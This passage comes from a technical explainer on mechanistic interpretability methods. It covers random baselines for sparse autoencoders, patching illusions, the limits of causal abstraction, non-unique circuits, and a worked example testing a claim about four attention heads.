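| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features from each SAE and tested whether the descriptions predicted when the features were active. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a nearly frozen decoder. They conclude that an SAE can score well on these tests without having found meaningful features. Among 73,728 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

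This is a serious criticism of the tests, but the headline comparison overstates how well the random versions perform. It uses the best score among the three random versions for each test, so the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the nearly frozen one. No single random version matches the trained SAE on every test. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across three layers of two language models, with three training runs for each version. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

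The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose r is a feature's random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it. Training can move the direction to

0.8r + 0.6f

which stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the "nearly frozen" directions can learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying *within* the permitted region, but a direction can be useful without matching a feature that closely. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they do clearly worse on editing.

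Other work suggests that trained SAEs do find something that random ones lack. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared the features that SAEs learn from different random starting points. In one layer of Pythia-410M, given enough training, these features were 4.3 to 4.7 times as similar as those of random dictionaries would be. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can seem to stop improving while the features are still no more consistent across starting points than chance. If training stops then, the SAE may look finished even though its features are largely arbitrary.

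The model might not use even consistent features, so this answers only part of the criticism. The tests are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard suite of SAE tests and found that two should not be used and the others are noisy. Korznikov and colleagues say their results count against current evaluation methods, not SAEs. Until the tests improve, a score of 0.90 for feature descriptions means little unless the researcher also reports the score of a random version.

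### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Many studies score a feature and then also patch its direction, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the model's output as expected even when the model does not normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

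On an input of 1, the network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using a difference in the first unit, which does not affect the output, to switch on the second, which is normally zero. This misleadingly makes it look as if the direction stores the input.

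The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. They looked for the signal about name order in a feed-forward layer that Wang and colleagues had found contributed little. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

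The layer's output matrix maps at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activations to zero. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the direction had been the model's real signal, removing a part with no effect on the output should have changed little. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed this check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

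A similar illusion can affect edits to a model's knowledge. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to a layer's weights can make the model state a different fact by opening a normally inactive path, even if that layer never stored the original fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the three-unit network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the axes turns the illusory direction into the genuine one. The distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, where such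 a rotation would have to combine activations from different components.

The GPT-2 result shows why a successful patch needs further checks. The patch establishes that a direction *can* control the answer. To show that the direction normally does so, the researcher should also patch the whole component, remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and check that the patch has not produced activations that never occur in ordinary runs.

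### Matching a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from testing one signal to testing a complete algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and maps each variable to part of the network's activations. For the indirect-object task, one variable might record which name came first. The researcher then gives the variable the value it has for another sentence, replaces the matching activations with those from that sentence, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The share of tests in which they agree is called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

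This test seems much stricter than comparing outputs, since the algorithm has to predict the effects of changes inside the network. But the result depends on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task. The set of inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough neurons to represent the algorithm's variables in the right order.

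The proof relies on a map flexible enough to compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces different activations, such a map can identify the input from them, calculate the algorithm's variables, and choose new activations that lead to the required output. A match obtained this way is not evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used a neural network as the map and matched a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task to Pythia language models with *random* weights, with 100% accuracy on held-out test sentences. With linear maps, accuracy for a 410-million-parameter model rose during training as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end.

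The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. In another experiment, an algorithm that began by copying one of the inputs stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map, perhaps because the maps were too small. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Still, the 100% accuracy on random models shows that a high score from a flexible map is not evidence by itself.

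Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that the model stores information linearly. Some information, such as numbers arranged along a helix, does not seem to fit that assumption. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A sensible precaution is to fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the model. If the score is just as high there, the trained model's score is not evidence of what training produced.

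### Several circuits for one network

Even with strict criteria and a perfect score, more than one account may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including

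(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

It seems natural to ask which of them the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first tested every candidate circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

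No network had just one circuit interpretation, and the problem got worse as the networks got larger. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

These counts treat the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so the number of distinct algorithms is much smaller. XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language task with thousands of varied sentences might rule out far more explanations, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits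 in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

One of several responses they discuss is that uniqueness may not matter. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any account that does this reliably. This response is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know how the model reached a decision. The auditor can read attention weights directly from the model, but no comparable record shows which algorithm a neuron belongs to.

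Another response is to combine criteria. The 85 circuits only had to reproduce the output with the rest of the network removed, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably reject some of them. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. Anyone who reports a circuit should therefore say how they searched for alternatives, and should call it *a* circuit for the behaviour unless they can rule out the others.

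### Answers known in advance

Researchers can check a method directly if they build the data themselves. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. When all features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one finding only 3. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features for each input, found 99.9% of the features.

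They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, especially the rare ones.

TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its randomised versions again came close to the trained one. Success on artificial data therefore doesn't guarantee success on a real model. But a method that can't recover features from artificial data, where they are linear directions, has little chance in a real model, where they may not be. *SynthSAEBench* uses larger and more realistic artificial data, with features that are correlated or form hierarchies, as a minimum test for SAEs.

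Researchers can test circuit-finding methods by converting a small program into a transformer's weights, so they know in advance which components a method should find. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on shared tasks, but mostly in ordinary language models whose true circuits nobody knows. Scores in those models depend on interventions, so they can show that one method finds more influential components than another, but not that either has found the right explanation.

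### Compact proofs

These tests all use a sample of inputs or interventions, but a proof can cover every case in a defined set. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explains how researchers can use proofs to measure understanding. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves its exact performance on that dataset, but this takes the most computation. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove almost as much with less computation. For instance, if a head copies any name it attends to, the proof may not need to check each name separately.

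A better explanation allows a shorter proof of a given guarantee. Gross and colleagues showed this for toy transformers in 2024. In later work on small networks trained on a type of algebra, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length.

The difficulty in larger models is that errors build up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error in the reconstruction at layer l, then

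εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and δₗ is the new error it adds. Suppose that K is 2 and δ is 0.1 in every layer. After ten layers, the bound is 102.3, even if the real error never exceeds 0.5. A bound that large proves nothing useful.

The proof treats features one at a time, so their interactions cause part of the new error. Training a crosscoder to reduce these interactions helped it keep 63% of its usual performance in one layer of a small model when only the strongest feature at each neuron was used, compared with 10% without this training. The method gives informative bounds for single feed-forward layers, but not yet for a whole model.

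Even a complete proof would guarantee only what it states. A short proof that a model answers 95% of a dataset correctly would show that someone had found real structure in the model. But the guarantee would not extend to other data, and the quantities in the proof might have no meaning a person could name.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

Which tests a researcher needs depends on what they want to claim. The table sets out the minimum evidence for five common claims.

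| Claim | Evidence needed | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| This input mattered | Removing it changes the answer more than removing random inputs of the same size, with more than one method of removal | Other inputs carry the same information and hide its effect |
| This variable means X | It responds to X and not to similar things on new examples, changing it has the effects that X should have, and random variables score clearly lower | It also carries other information |
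| This route carried the decision | Changing the signal on the route changes the answer as predicted, and the sending component provides that signal in ordinary runs | The intervention has opened a route the model does not normally use |
| The account covers most of the decision | The named parts are enough to produce most of the result, removing them destroys most of it, and the researcher reports the remainder | A different account passes the same tests |
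| The account predicts behaviour on new inputs | Predictions made in advance, including predictions of failure, are correct on inputs that differ in several ways | The new inputs are too similar to the old ones |

The claims are partly independent. Someone can show that a word mattered without knowing the route its information took, or that a circuit accounts for most of a decision without knowing what any part of it represents. Models designed to be readable need the same evidence. A concept bottleneck can give each concept's exact contribution, which helps with coverage, but leakage can still make the concepts' names misleading.

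### Testing a claim about four heads

Suppose a researcher claims that four attention heads in a language model "work out who receives the gift" in sentences like the one about Mary and John. On sentences built from one template, the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.0 on average. Ablating the four heads reduces this difference to 0.6, a fall of 80%.

To check this against chance, the researcher ablates 1,000 random sets of four heads, matched to the originals by layer. Three of these sets reduce the difference by at least as much as the original four heads do, so p = 4/1,001, or about 0.004. The original heads are more important for this template than most comparable sets.

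However, if the researcher found the heads by looking for large effects, a low p-value is expected, because the search was designed to find such sets. It also doesn't show that these four heads are special. A model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 small, has about 17 million possible sets of four. If 3 in every 1,000 had as large an effect, there would be about 50,000 of them. Many would share heads with the original set, and matching by layer would reduce the number, but the researcher should examine the three random sets that did as well before calling the original set *the* circuit.

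Next, the researcher keeps the four heads and replaces the output of every other head with its average. The logit difference is 2.4, or 80% of the original 3.0. This supports a claim about coverage, provided the researcher adds that the feed-forward layers were still running. The other heads produced 0.6 without these four, so the two results add up to the original. There is no sign that backup heads took over, although compensation in one direction could have cancelled out an interaction in the other.

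None of this shows that the heads identify who receives the gift. They might copy a name that earlier heads had already selected, or suppress the wrong one. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher would have to patch the signals entering and leaving the heads and check which account predicts the name the model then gives.

Finally, the researcher tries a new template, and ablating the heads reduces the logit difference by only 30%. The original claim wasn't limited to one template, so it fails this test. The researcher can still say that *on the first template, these four heads are jointly important for choosing the correct name and, with the feed-forward layers running, are enough to produce about 80% of the model's preference for it*. On the second template, the researcher can report the 30% fall, but should repeat the comparison with random sets before calling the heads important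 there, because ablating four random heads might reduce the logit difference just as much.
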